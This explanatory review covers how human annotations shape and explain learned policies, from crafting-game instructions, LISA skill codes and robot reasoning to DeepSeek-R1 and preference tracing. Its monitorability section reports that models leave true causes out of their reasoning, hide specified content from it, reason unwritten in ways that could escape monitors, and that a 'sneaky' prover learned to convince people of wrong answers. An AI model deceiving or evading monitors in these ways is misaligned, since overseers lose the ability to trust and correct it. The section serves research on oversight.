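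Imitation alone worked poorly. Even with generated instructions, it solved about 40% of one-step crafts, 15% of two-step crafts, 5% of three-step crafts and no five-step crafts. These figures come from a correction, because a bug had lowered those in the original table. After training with reward, the agent with instructions did well on the 14 crafts in the data, but so did the two agents with substitute networks. The words in the instructions therefore did little to improve performance on familiar tasks.

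They made a difference on 35 crafts for which the agent had received neither demonstrations nor reward. These crafts recombine familiar parts. For example, the training data include cobblestone stairs and an iron ingot, and one of the test crafts is a cobblestone ingot. The table gives the average success rate over 100 games per craft.

| Training | 18 two-step crafts (%) | 12 three-step crafts (%) | 5 five-step crafts (%) | All 35 (%) |
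|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 46 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Demonstrations and reward | 81 | 39 | 0 | 55 |
| The same, with a network that predicts the next state | 33 | 16 | 0 | 22 |
| The same, with a network that reconstructs the state | 55 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| Demonstrations, instructions and reward | 98 | 49 | 10 | 69 |

The 14-point lead over demonstrations and reward is uneven across crafts. Nearly half of it comes from the cobblestone, brick and diamond doors, where the agent succeeded 97% to 99% of the time with instructions and 18% to 37% without them. Both agents did poorly on many of the longer crafts. Of the 17 crafts with three or five steps, the agent with instructions scored 3% or less on seven, and the agent without them scored zero on eleven. Ingots were a particular problem. The only ingot in the training data was iron, and when the goal was a gold ingot, the generator sometimes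 wrote "go to iron ingot and press craft".

In another test, Chen and colleagues gave the agent demonstrations of three crafts but no reward for them. With every available demonstration, the agent trained with instructions completed the three-step craft 74% of the time, compared with 22% for the agent trained on demonstrations and reward without instructions and about 50% for the better of the two substitutes. With only about 20 demonstrations per craft, the agent trained with instructions succeeded 87% of the time on two steps but 5% of the time on three steps.

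They also tried the reverse, giving reward but no demonstrations for new crafts. The agent with instructions learned to score 65% on five-step crafts, while the agent that had started from demonstrations alone scored zero on crafts of every length. They think the second agent had overfitted to its original tasks. That zero is odd because the same kind of agent had scored at least 18% on every unseen two-step craft without extra training. I would trust the table more than this comparison.

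### Whether the instructions explain the moves

The generated instructions help to show whether an error comes from the instruction generator or the policy. The generator is at fault if it produces an instruction to get iron when the agent needs gold, while the policy is at fault if the agent doesn't follow a correct instruction. When the agent fails to craft an item, the generator tends to keep producing the same instruction, so an observer can see which step failed.

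However, the instruction does not fully determine what the agent does. The policy receives the generator's internal vector rather than the words, and this vector can differ between two moments with the same sentence. The policy also receives the whole state, including the goal. It needs the state, since a version that received only the instruction could not solve even one-step crafts. But this means that information can affect the agent's actions without appearing in the instruction. In one successful run that Chen and colleagues print, the goal was a leather door. The last instruction was to go to the leather boots bench and craft leather, which would have led a reader to expect boots, but the agent made a leather door.

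The study's evidence for explainability is a set of printed examples and the observation that the instructions usually match the recipes. It did not test whether the text helps people predict the agent's next move.

### Skill codes in LISA

Workers in the crafting game had to mark where each instruction began and ended. Garg, Vaidyanath and colleagues (2022) wanted to avoid this in *LISA*. Each of their trajectories has a single description of the whole task, such as "open a door and pick up the ball", and the network has to learn what the parts are.

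LISA does so with a *codebook*, a short list of vectors that it learns during training. It uses 20 or 50 of them, depending on the task. A network called the skill predictor takes the description and the states so far and outputs a vector z̃. LISA replaces this with the nearest vector in the codebook:

z = arg min over k of ‖z̃ − zᵏ‖

That vector is the *skill code*. The policy receives the code and the last few states, but never the description. It chooses actions for ten steps and then gets a new code. With 50 codes, the skill predictor can pass on at most log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits every ten steps. This is far too little to transmit a sentence, so the codes have to stand for reusable pieces of behaviour.

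The training loss is

L = L_BC + λ ‖sg[z] − z̃‖²

The first term is the behaviour-cloning loss on the policy's actions. The second pulls the predicted vector towards the code it was rounded to; sg means that training treats z as fixed in this term. If the predictor outputs (0.8, 0.3) and the codebook contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), LISA rounds the output to (1, 0), and the squared distance is 0.13. Each code also moves towards the running average of the predictions rounded to it. Rounding has no useful gradient, so LISA copies the gradient at the code back to the prediction, which lets both networks train together.

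Nothing in the loss asks the codes to reproduce the description. Garg and colleagues explain why they still carry its meaning through the mutual information between codes and language:

I(z; l) = H(z) − H(z | l)

H(z) is high when the agent uses many different codes, and H(z | l) is low when the description l makes the next code easy to predict. They argue that the second term of the loss lowers H(z | l), while imitation keeps H(z) high because different behaviours need different codes. The estimated mutual information did rise during training.

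They compared LISA with a *flat* policy, a network of about the same size that reads the description directly. In BabyAI, a grid world with several rooms, success rates over three training runs were as follows.

| BabyAI level | 1,000 trajectories: LISA / flat (%) | 10,000: LISA / flat (%) | 100,000: LISA / flat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToSeq | 59.4 / 49.3 | 65.4 / 62.1 | 77.2 / 74.1 |
| SynthSeq | 46.3 / 42.3 | 53.3 / 52.1 | 61.2 / 64.2 |
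| BossLevel | 49.1 / 44.5 | 58.0 / 60.1 | 69.8 / 72.0 |

Skill codes help most when data are scarce, and on the two harder levels the flat policy overtakes them as data grow. This makes sense because reusable parts are more valuable when more of the test instructions are new. On BossLevel, 77% of test instructions are absent from a training set of 1,000 trajectories, and 51% are absent from one of 100,000. The differences on BossLevel are small compared with the variation between runs, so the clearest gain is the ten points on GoToSeq.

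The gains were larger on a simulated robot arm that opens drawers, turns a tap and moves mugs. Working from camera images, LISA succeeded 40% of the time and the flat policy 15%. On 15 new instructions that join two tasks, such as "shut drawer and turn faucet right", LISA succeeded 20.9% of the time and the flat policy 13.3%. LISA's rate is about 57% higher, although Garg and colleagues call it nearly double.

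The evidence LISA provides for the claim about human knowledge is limited in two ways. LISA learns by imitation and never uses a reward, so its results do not show that annotations improve reinforcement learning. Also, a program generates BabyAI's instructions from a fixed grammar, so only the robot data contain language from people. For those data, crowd workers described what the arm had done in recordings of largely random movement. LISA led by 40% to 15% when the test instructions used familiar wording, but only by 27.4% to 27.0% when people had freely rephrased them.

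### What a skill code tells an observer

Garg and colleagues interpreted the skill codes, which are only numbers, by counting the words that appeared in the instructions while each code was active. For code 14 on the robot arm, the words were about closing the drawer. When the researchers held the policy on code 14 for a whole episode, the arm usually closed the drawer.

They also checked whether the code depended on the instruction or only on the scene, since an open drawer might trigger it whatever the instruction. They started with the drawer open and gave different commands. "Close drawer", "close container" and "push drawer" each produced code 14 in all 20 runs. Commands to do something else with the drawer, or to close or push something else, never produced it. This is better evidence than a list of plausible sentences because it shows what happens when the input changes or, in the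 test with a fixed code, when the readable step itself changes.

However, the word counts separate the codes poorly in BabyAI because most instructions share the same few words. Controlling the arm by picking codes by hand also worked less well than using the trained predictor. In one attempt, the arm closed the drawer, then pulled it open again while reaching for the tap. Garg and colleagues did not test whether the codes helped other people predict the agent's behavior.

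Restricting the output to a short list of readable codes has a mixed effect on performance. On BossLevel with 1,000 trajectories, a version free to output any vector reached 51%, compared with 47% for the readable codes, in a single run. On the robot arm, when the policy received exact positions instead of images, the readable codes reached 66.7%, compared with 60.0% for the unrestricted version. Neither result suggests that using readable codes greatly reduces performance.

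### Robots that state a movement or a plan

Robotics researchers have returned to annotating trajectories with language, now describing smaller movements. *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trains a robot to produce a phrase such as "move arm forward" and then to use the phrase, the camera image and the task to produce the exact movement. The researchers found that people who labelled recordings with such phrases were inconsistent, misjudged directions because of the camera angle and often misplaced the moment when one movement changed to another. They therefore wrote a program that annotates human demonstrations by deriving the phrases from the robot's recorded motion, which yielded over 2,500 different phrases.

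On eight difficult kitchen tasks, RT-H succeeded 40% of the time, against 25% for RT-2, the same kind of model without the phrases. In an ablation, the model did much worse when each phrase was replaced with an arbitrary number, even though the numbers distinguished the same movements. The words themselves therefore helped, probably because phrases for related movements, such as "move arm forward" and "move arm forward and close gripper", share words that show how the movements are related.

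The phrases also affect what the robot does. When Belkhale and colleagues replaced the model's phrase with the correct one, its error in predicting the demonstrated movements fell from 23.6 to 17.8. Some of this reduction is expected, because the program had computed the correct phrase from those same movements. An operator can also type a different phrase while the robot is working, and with this help the robot completed nearly all its attempts. After training on 30 corrected episodes per task, its success rate without help rose from 40% to 63%. RT-2's success rate fell from 25% to 13% after it was trained on the same number of corrections made by remote control. Typed corrections changed only the phrase, so the resulting movements stayed close to those the model had already learned.

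The robot also sometimes failed in a new way, closing its gripper and then repeatedly producing "close gripper" without moving on. A policy without phrases might not have got stuck like this, but the repeated phrase made the fault easy to identify.

A longer text can include the plan as well as the movement. In *embodied chain-of-thought reasoning*, which Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced, the robot writes out the following before it acts:

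1. the task in its own words
2. a plan
3. the current sub-task, with a reason
4. the next movement, such as "move left"
5. the position of its gripper in the image
6. the names and positions of the objects

Programs again supplied the labels. Vision models located the objects and the gripper. Gemini, Google's language model, wrote a plan and reasons to fit the demonstrator's movements. The reasons are therefore a language model's guess at why the person moved that way, whereas the worker in the crafting game stated the intention before acting.

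The text improved performance considerably. Zawalski and colleagues ran 314 real-robot trials per method, many with unfamiliar objects or instructions. From a familiar camera angle, the robot succeeded 66% of the time, against 44% for the same model trained on the same demonstrations without text. From an unfamiliar angle, the success rates were 64% and 30%. A version that wrote only about sub-tasks reached 48% from both angles. Much of the benefit therefore came from relating the text to positions and movements.

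The text also helped people find and correct faults. In one failure, the robot had labelled a hammer as a screwdriver and reached for it. On tasks where the robot succeeded only 32% of the time, Zawalski and colleagues let an operator interrupt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT used the remark to rewrite the robot's text, and success rose by 48 percentage points, so the text must influence the actions. The researchers warn, though, that the model could write one plan and carry out another, and report only that text and action often agree.

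Nearly all of this work uses imitation learning. Belkhale and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work, suggesting that an agent could explore more efficiently by trying phrases than by trying raw movements. *Mind to Hand* (2025), from the robotics company Astribot, does use reinforcement learning. It describes a robot model, Lumo-1, that first learns to reason about scenes, then learns to act after reasoning, and is finally trained with reinforcement learning to make its actions consistent with its reasoning. This makes agreement between words and actions part of the training goal, which is the opposite approach to freezing the generator. Training for agreement alone could still allow drift if the model could achieve it by writing vaguer plans.

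### Keeping the gain without the text

Writing all this text is slow. Zawalski and colleagues' robot produces about 350 tokens (pieces of text or action) per movement, while the plain model produces seven. Researchers therefore asked whether the robot needs to write anything after training.

In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025), Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (led by a different Chen) tested three reasons why the text might help. Learning to write it might train the network to detect the right features of a scene, or make the actions easier to learn at first. The extra tokens could also help by giving the network more computation. To test this third reason, they replaced the text with meaningless tokens, and performance did not improve. Showing the text during training without asking the network to produce it helped a little.

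Learning to write the text helped most, even if the robot didn't write any while acting. One version trained on a mixture of examples with and without text, then acted without writing any. On a simulated benchmark of 90 tasks, it succeeded about 90% of the time, as did the version that wrote everything out. On a real robot, writing the text still gave the best results, but the versions that acted without writing it beat ordinary training by 10 to 19 points and were about three times as fast as the one that wrote it.

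*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), from Tsinghua University, Xiaomi and others, studied the same question using nearly a million machine-labelled trajectories. It first measured the value of each kind of text on a benchmark where the model scored 19.0% without any. Describing the next movement added 4.1 points, and tracing the gripper's future path added 4.8. Stating the goal, the plan or the sub-task on its own slightly lowered the score. Using all the kinds together added 8.2 points. The goals and plans, which a person would most like to read, therefore helped the robot only when combined with details of movement.

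A model that writes text before acting got worse as the researchers added labelled data from more robots, losing 3.6 points on familiar tasks by the fourth source. The researchers attribute this to errors in the machine-made labels, which the model learns to reproduce and then acts on. Their own model, ERVLA, learns from the text but acts without it. It improved steadily with more data and scored 86.9% on a simulated test of robustness, against 70.8% for a version trained without the text.

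These results show that annotations improve performance largely by shaping what the network learns, and that this gain remains when the robot stops producing text. The explanation is lost, however, because there is no reasoning to read. ERVLA's training includes a switch that turns the reasoning on, so an operator could still ask for it. The robot would then base its actions on the text, which it does not do in normal use, so a plan written on request may not describe how it behaves otherwise.

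## Starting language models from human-written reasoning

A large language model produces both its reasoning and its answer as text from the same network, whereas a robot can move its arm without producing any text. Developers can train the model's reasoning on examples that people have written or edited, or they can reward correct answers and let the reasoning develop by itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried both on one base model and described the results in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) later published a version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

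### Text as states and actions

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. The state is the question and whatever the model has written so far. The action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the network gives to each possible token. The environment only appends the chosen token. A complete response is a trajectory, and in mathematics the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This reward is very sparse because it comes only at the end of a response, and the maths examples DeepSeek collected average about 6,100 tokens.

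A worked solution is an annotated trajectory, in which the answer completes the task and the working describes how the answer was reached. Training a model to reproduce such solutions, called *supervised fine-tuning*, is behaviour cloning with tokens as the actions.

In the crafting game, Chen and colleagues could freeze the instruction generator to keep its language from drifting. But a language model uses the same weights to write its reasoning and its answer, so rewarding the answer also changes the reasoning.

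### From marking steps to checking answers

One remedy for such a late reward is to have people mark every step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), labellers judged each step of model-written solutions to competition-style maths problems. They marked a step as positive if it was correct and reasonable, and could mark an ambiguous step as neutral. They produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labels were used to train a *process reward model*, a network that scores individual steps.

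The researchers expected step labels to improve accuracy by showing where a solution went wrong, and expected credit for approved steps to encourage reasoning that people can read. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) supports the first expectation, describing process reward models as more reliable than models that judge only the outcome. The case for readability is weaker, because the labels record whether a step is correct and reasonable, not whether a reader can follow it. The labelling was also so expensive that the researchers could not test their design choices at full scale.

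DeepSeek tried a process reward model, which scores intermediate reasoning steps, and dropped it for three reasons. General reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and manual labeling doesn't scale. And a language model trained against a learned reward model comes to exploit its mistakes, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek still found the process reward model good at ranking finished responses. Long reasoning is also hard to score partway through, because the language model often revises what it wrote earlier. A wrong line may lead to a correction and then to the right answer, so a partial response is a poor predictor of the final reward.

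Step labels have not disappeared, but a recent check illustrates the problem of judging reasoning. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a model to answer questions by searching for documents, using step labels from another language model. An audit compared these labels with a frontier model's judgements using κ, a measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. It found κ = 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps. The researchers put the last figure down to the subjectivity of deciding whether a passage of thinking adds useful information. (Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit.)

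A program can check a final answer much more reliably than a learned judge can check the steps leading to it, either by comparing the answer with the known one or by running submitted code against tests. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tries to make checking steps more reliable too, by replacing the learned judge with checks derived from the declared type of each program component. These checks need no human labels. No such checks exist for ordinary reasoning in prose, and a reward for the final answer gives no credit for reasoning that people can follow.

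### R1-Zero, trained by reward alone

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on this kind of reward. A template required the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a score for using the markers. The markers show a reader where the reasoning is, but the reward did not depend on what the reasoning contained.

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several responses to the same question. It gives response i the advantage

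Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r is the list of rewards in the group. DeepSeek used groups of 16. If four responses are right and twelve wrong, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token of the right responses more likely, including any useless remarks they contain. If all 16 are wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

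An untrained agent on the grid would be stuck at that point, but R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which already solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. After training, R1-Zero solved 77.9%. Its responses became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek had earlier tried models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but they showed no real improvement on the same test and tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer.

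Guo and colleagues argue that human solutions can hold a model back, both because of the usual limits of cloning and because people tend to leave out the checking and backtracking that helped them reach an answer. R1-Zero's score supports this argument, but it does not show that the model could do without human reasoning. R1-Zero went without selected examples only after its base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code from the web, including, as DeepSeek acknowledges, many answers written by OpenAI's models.

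However, the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single response. DeepSeek used a KL penalty, like the one that keeps the Diplomacy agent close to human play, to discourage the model from straying from a reference policy. But the penalty was weak, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. The penalty therefore limited how fast the model changed without limiting how far it could eventually move from human writing.

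### R1 and its edited examples

For R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on several thousand readable examples, which it calls *cold-start* data. It made them as follows:

1. R1-Zero answered thousands of varied questions several times each.
2. Programs kept the responses with correct answers and a readable format, and removed those with repetition or mixed languages.
3. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style.
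4. A language model used the rewritten examples as a pattern for the rest, and translated reasoning into the language of the question where necessary.
5. People checked the results.

The annotators therefore edited more than they wrote. They mainly supplied the style, while the mathematical content came from a model trained with reinforcement learning. In the crafting game, by contrast, each worker typed an intention before acting on it.

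DeepSeek then trained the model with reinforcement learning, including a reward for keeping to one language. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning samples, keeping only correct ones without mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It fine-tuned the original base model on these and 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as writing and translation. A last round of reinforcement learning added helpfulness and harmlessness scores from learned reward models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover R1, suggests that such reward models were usable only at this stage, when the model's reasoning was already solid. Even so, DeepSeek used these scores only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. In a separate test, the helpfulness score had kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems.

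| Test (score in %) | R1-Zero | After edited examples | After first reward training | After 800,000 samples | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (maths) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

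Training on the few thousand edited examples raised the AIME score from the base model's 15.6% to 59.0%. Part of this gain is due to R1-Zero, because the examples passed on reasoning it had learned by trial and error. The trained model still scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributes this gap to the small number of examples, but the model had not yet had any reward training of its own.

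The finished R1 reasons more readably than R1-Zero but does not do better on every benchmark. It is better at programming and much better at following instructions, barely ahead on AIME, and behind on science questions and the Chinese olympiad, CNMO. The olympiad result deserves some weight because the 2024 contest took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised it. Because the training stages changed several things at once, the table cannot show how much of any difference comes from the readable style.

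DeepSeek tested one part of readability separately. The language-consistency reward is the share of words in the target language:

R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words)

A reward term for language consistency gives 0.95 to reasoning with 950 English words out of 1,000 on an English question. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this term. The term kept language consistency stable, whereas the model otherwise mixed languages more and more as training went on. Maths scores hardly changed with the term, and programming scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning that stays in one language. This kind of readability therefore reduced performance only a little, though the model was far smaller than R1.

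Counting words in one language is a weak measure of readability, since text entirely in English can still be impossible to follow. R1's score also rose from 24.7% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which of two responses is better. But the judge saw only R1's final summary, so the test did not assess the reasoning. None of these tests had people try to follow the reasoning or predict the answer from it.

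DeepSeek chose the conversational style partly because users find first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging. R1 tends to write "I", whereas R1-Zero writes "we" or avoids first-person pronouns. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the vivid patterns mainly reflect its developers' choices. A phrase like "Hmm, let me check that" may therefore show how the developers wanted the reasoning to read rather than how the model thinks.

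Demonstrations clearly helped smaller models. DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter model by reward alone and fine-tuned another of the same size on the 800,000 samples. The fine-tuned model did much better on every test. Most of those samples, however, came from a stronger model.

### Training solutions that people can check

Developers can also reward a model partly for writing solutions that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained three kinds of model in alternating rounds. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The sneaky prover keeps finding the verifier's weak points, so the verifier becomes harder to fool,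 and the helpful prover has to write solutions that a small model can check.

They then asked people to judge the solutions in limited time. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. Few studies in this field measure the effect on human readers, and this one found a benefit. It also found a danger, because the same procedure produced a model that was increasingly good at convincing people that wrong solutions were correct.

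Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check also makes it somewhat less accurate, a loss that researchers call the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) attributes this loss largely to training one model for both correctness and ease of checking. Its method leaves the solver unchanged and trains a second model, a translator, to rewrite the solver's solution so that a verifier can check it. Accuracy did not fall, and the solutions appeared easier to read, though the researchers left a proper test with people for later work.

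When solving and translating are separate jobs, the translated solution can help someone decide whether an answer is right, which is often all they need. Its accuracy as an account of how the solver found the answer depends on the accuracy of the solver's own text and how faithfully the translator follows it. DeepSeek had a similar concern when it used a model to write summaries for R1's first examples, and its prompt forbade adding reasoning steps that were not in the original.

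### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

The solver's own text may be a poor account of how it reached its answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, see written reasoning as an unusual but fragile opportunity for people or programs to look for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They expect some misbehaviour to escape notice. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Both positions allow for reasoning that is useful but incomplete.

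Researchers test this by asking what a reader can infer from the text. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) groups the tests into three types: intervention, process and outcome-property. In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt and look for the effect. Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions with C, then changes every answer to B when the researchers add a note saying that a professor favours B. The note must have caused the change. If the reasoning mentions the note in only 40 cases, a reader would miss the true cause in the other 60, even if the reasoning looked sensible.

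A process test checks which steps the model took, such as whether it used a particular theorem. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates this from the question of why the model gave its answer. The distinction matters for R1-style reasoning because a solution could set out every calculation accurately but omit that the model was working towards an answer suggested in the prompt. As its title indicates, the paper also rejects the common view that a monitor can rely on the text whenever the model needs to write to solve the problem.

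How much a model can do without writing still matters, because a readable step explains an action only if the action depends on the step's content. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this by having models solve maths problems without written working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. When such a model does write out its working for a 20-minute problem, the answer may not depend on that working.

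The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test did not measure how often models omit things unprompted. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

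Training can also make the reasoning text less informative. Suspected causes include penalties for reasoning that a monitor flags and graders that are accidentally shown the reasoning when they should score only the output. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds flawed rewards to the list. When training R1, DeepSeek scored helpfulness on the final summary alone, to interfere less with the reasoning, but scored harmlessness on the whole response. A model can raise such a harmlessness score by reasoning more safely or by writing reasoning that looks safer, and the score does not distinguish the two.

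Human annotators made R1's examples easier to read, but they could not see whatever else in the network had produced the answers. Their edits therefore can't show whether the text reflects how the model reached those answers, which needs a separate test.

### Tracing a response to human preferences

Another kind of explanation leaves the reasoning aside and looks for the human input behind a response. It applies to models trained by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model r learns from these choices that

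P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where x is the prompt and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. A lead of 1 in reward corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. The language model then learns to write responses with high rewards.

If it writes a bad response, some of the comparisons may have taught the reward model to overrate it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, try to find them. They describe each prompt and response by a list of numbers φ, taken from the last layer of the reward model before its output. Each human comparison becomes a difference, the φ of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The method then looks for a small set of comparisons whose weighted average reproduces the bad response:

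φ(x̄, ȳ) = Σ ωᵢ [φ(xᵢ, preferred) − φ(xᵢ, rejected)]

The weights ωᵢ are positive or zero and add up to 1. For example, if two comparisons have the differences (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the bad response is at (0.7, 0.3), the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The reward is linear in φ, so the same weights apply to it. If the preferred responses led by 2 and 1 in reward, the bad response gets 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. The algorithm starts with the nearest comparison and adds the next nearest until a weighted average of the differences matches the response. If no weighted average of the whole data set matches exactly, the algorithm uses the closest one.

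The result is a list of choices that people made, which a person can read and dispute. A choice may have been a mistake, or it may have made sense for its original prompt but be misleading for another.

To test fidelity, Liu and colleagues made the reward model unlearn the comparisons they had found by running its training in reverse on those examples. They then retrained the language model on the prompts it had answered badly, with a penalty for changing its good answers. On the bad prompts, automatic judges preferred the new response to the old one in 69% to 81% of cases, depending on the model, task and judge. On new prompts, with GPT-4 as judge, the models' win rate over their starting point rose by 4 to 13 percentage points.

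This is decent evidence that the method finds useful data, but somewhat weaker evidence that it finds the cause, because extra training on the prompts that went wrong might help no matter which comparisons the reward model unlearned. Unlearning an equal number of randomly chosen comparisons would be a stricter control. Liu and colleagues also recognise that different sets of comparisons can reproduce the same response, and the method prioritises nearby ones without proving that they had the most influence. The models were small, with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. Reward models and GPT-4 determined the win rates, and people helped only to set the threshold for a bad response.

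The method also depends on people making the choices. To train R1 to be helpful, DeepSeek used 66,000 pairs of responses and had DeepSeek-V3 pick the better one in each. Tracing one of R1's responses through those pairs would lead to another model's choice, which would also need explaining.

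## Using marked features, named concepts and written rules

When people compare two responses or mark an action as good or bad, they don't say why. They can give a reason by marking the objects that matter, naming the facts a decision should depend on, or writing rules. Each kind of reason has helped agents learn, but the reason does not always stay readable in the trained policy.

### Boxing the objects that matter

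Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, asked trainers for both a verdict and a reason. (This is a different Guan from the one who led *Monitoring Monitorability*.) Their method, EXPAND, is for agents that see their surroundings as images, and works as follows:

1. Every few episodes, the trainer watches a recording of the agent's latest attempt.
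2. The trainer marks actions as good or bad and boxes the objects that matter. In the driving game Enduro, software finds and follows the cars and lanes, so the trainer mostly just removes the irrelevant ones.
3. EXPAND makes five copies of each marked image and blurs everything outside the boxes, by a different amount in each copy.
4. The agent learns from the game's reward by Q-learning, and from two extra losses based on the verdicts and the boxes.

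The *advantage loss* compares the trainer's verdict with the agent's action values. If the trainer marked action a as good, the loss is the amount by which a falls short of the highest-valued action a*:

L_good = Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a)

If the trainer marked a as bad, there is a loss only when the agent ranks it highest. Training then pushes it below the second-best action a₂, with a margin of 0.05:

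L_bad = Q(s, a) − [Q(s, a₂) − 0.05]

The boxes define a mask M, which is 1 inside them and 0 outside. A blurred copy of image x is

f(x) = M · x + (1 − M) · blur(x)

(The published formula has M and 1 − M the other way round, which would blur the boxes, but the text makes the intention clear.) The *invariance loss* is the average change in the action values when the background is blurred:

L_inv = average over copies i and actions a of |Q(s, a) − Q(fᵢ(s), a)|

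EXPAND adds the advantage loss and 0.1 times the invariance loss to the ordinary Q-learning loss. It also applies the advantage loss to the blurred copies.

Suppose an agent in early training stands next to the key on the grid and wrongly values stepping left at 0.57 and "use" at 0.51. The trainer marks "left" as bad and boxes the agent and the key. The advantage loss is 0.57 − (0.51 − 0.05) = 0.11. In a copy of the image with the background blurred, the values are 0.47 for "left" and 0.55 for "use". Counting only these two actions, the invariance loss is (0.10 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.07, which adds 0.007 to the total loss. The reversed ranking shows that something in the background had misled the agent. The invariance loss would be zero if both images gave the same wrong values, so the agent still needs the trainer's label to learn which action is better.

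Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on a taxi task and four Atari games, mostly with a synthetic oracle in which a trained agent supplied the verdicts and hand-written code drew the boxes. On the taxi task and Pong, EXPAND reached near-optimal play with 35% fewer samples. On Enduro, it consistently scored above 60 after 80,000 samples, while DQN-TAMER, an earlier method that learns from verdicts, needed 120,000. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, EXPAND did no better than the same agent trained on verdicts alone.

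The benefit depended on knowing where to blur. When Guan and colleagues blurred the whole image or cropped it at random, the agent did no better than with verdicts alone, and on some tasks it did worse. They also tried EXPAND with real trainers, three graduate students who spent up to half an hour labelling Enduro. EXPAND again clearly beat training on verdicts alone, but the test covered one game with three runs per method, so it is only a first indication that people can replace the oracle.

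### Making the agent look where people look

A more direct use of the boxes is to train the agent's saliency map to match them. If this worked, the agent would learn from the human explanation and produce a similar one. Guan and colleagues tried this with a network that produces a saliency map as it plays, adding a loss for the squared difference between the map and the trainer's boxes. The agent failed to learn a usable policy on any of the five tasks.

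They suggest that learning to predict the boxes conflicted with learning to earn reward. The weight on the matching loss may also have been too high, since they took it from earlier work on supervised learning. Another method trained a separate network to predict the boxes and hide the rest of the image from the agent. It improved performance in Pong but hurt it in the more complex games, probably because the agent lost useful information whenever the prediction was wrong.

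A human explanation can improve an agent's learning without enabling the agent to explain its decisions. An EXPAND agent, for example, outputs only action values. An observer knows that training discouraged it from relying on the background, but not how it uses the cars inside the boxes.

Drawing boxes also takes effort, whereas people look at the important objects anyway while they do a task. In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded where 20 people looked while they operated a robot by remote control, covering 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks. Recording gaze requires an eye tracker but no extra work from the operator.

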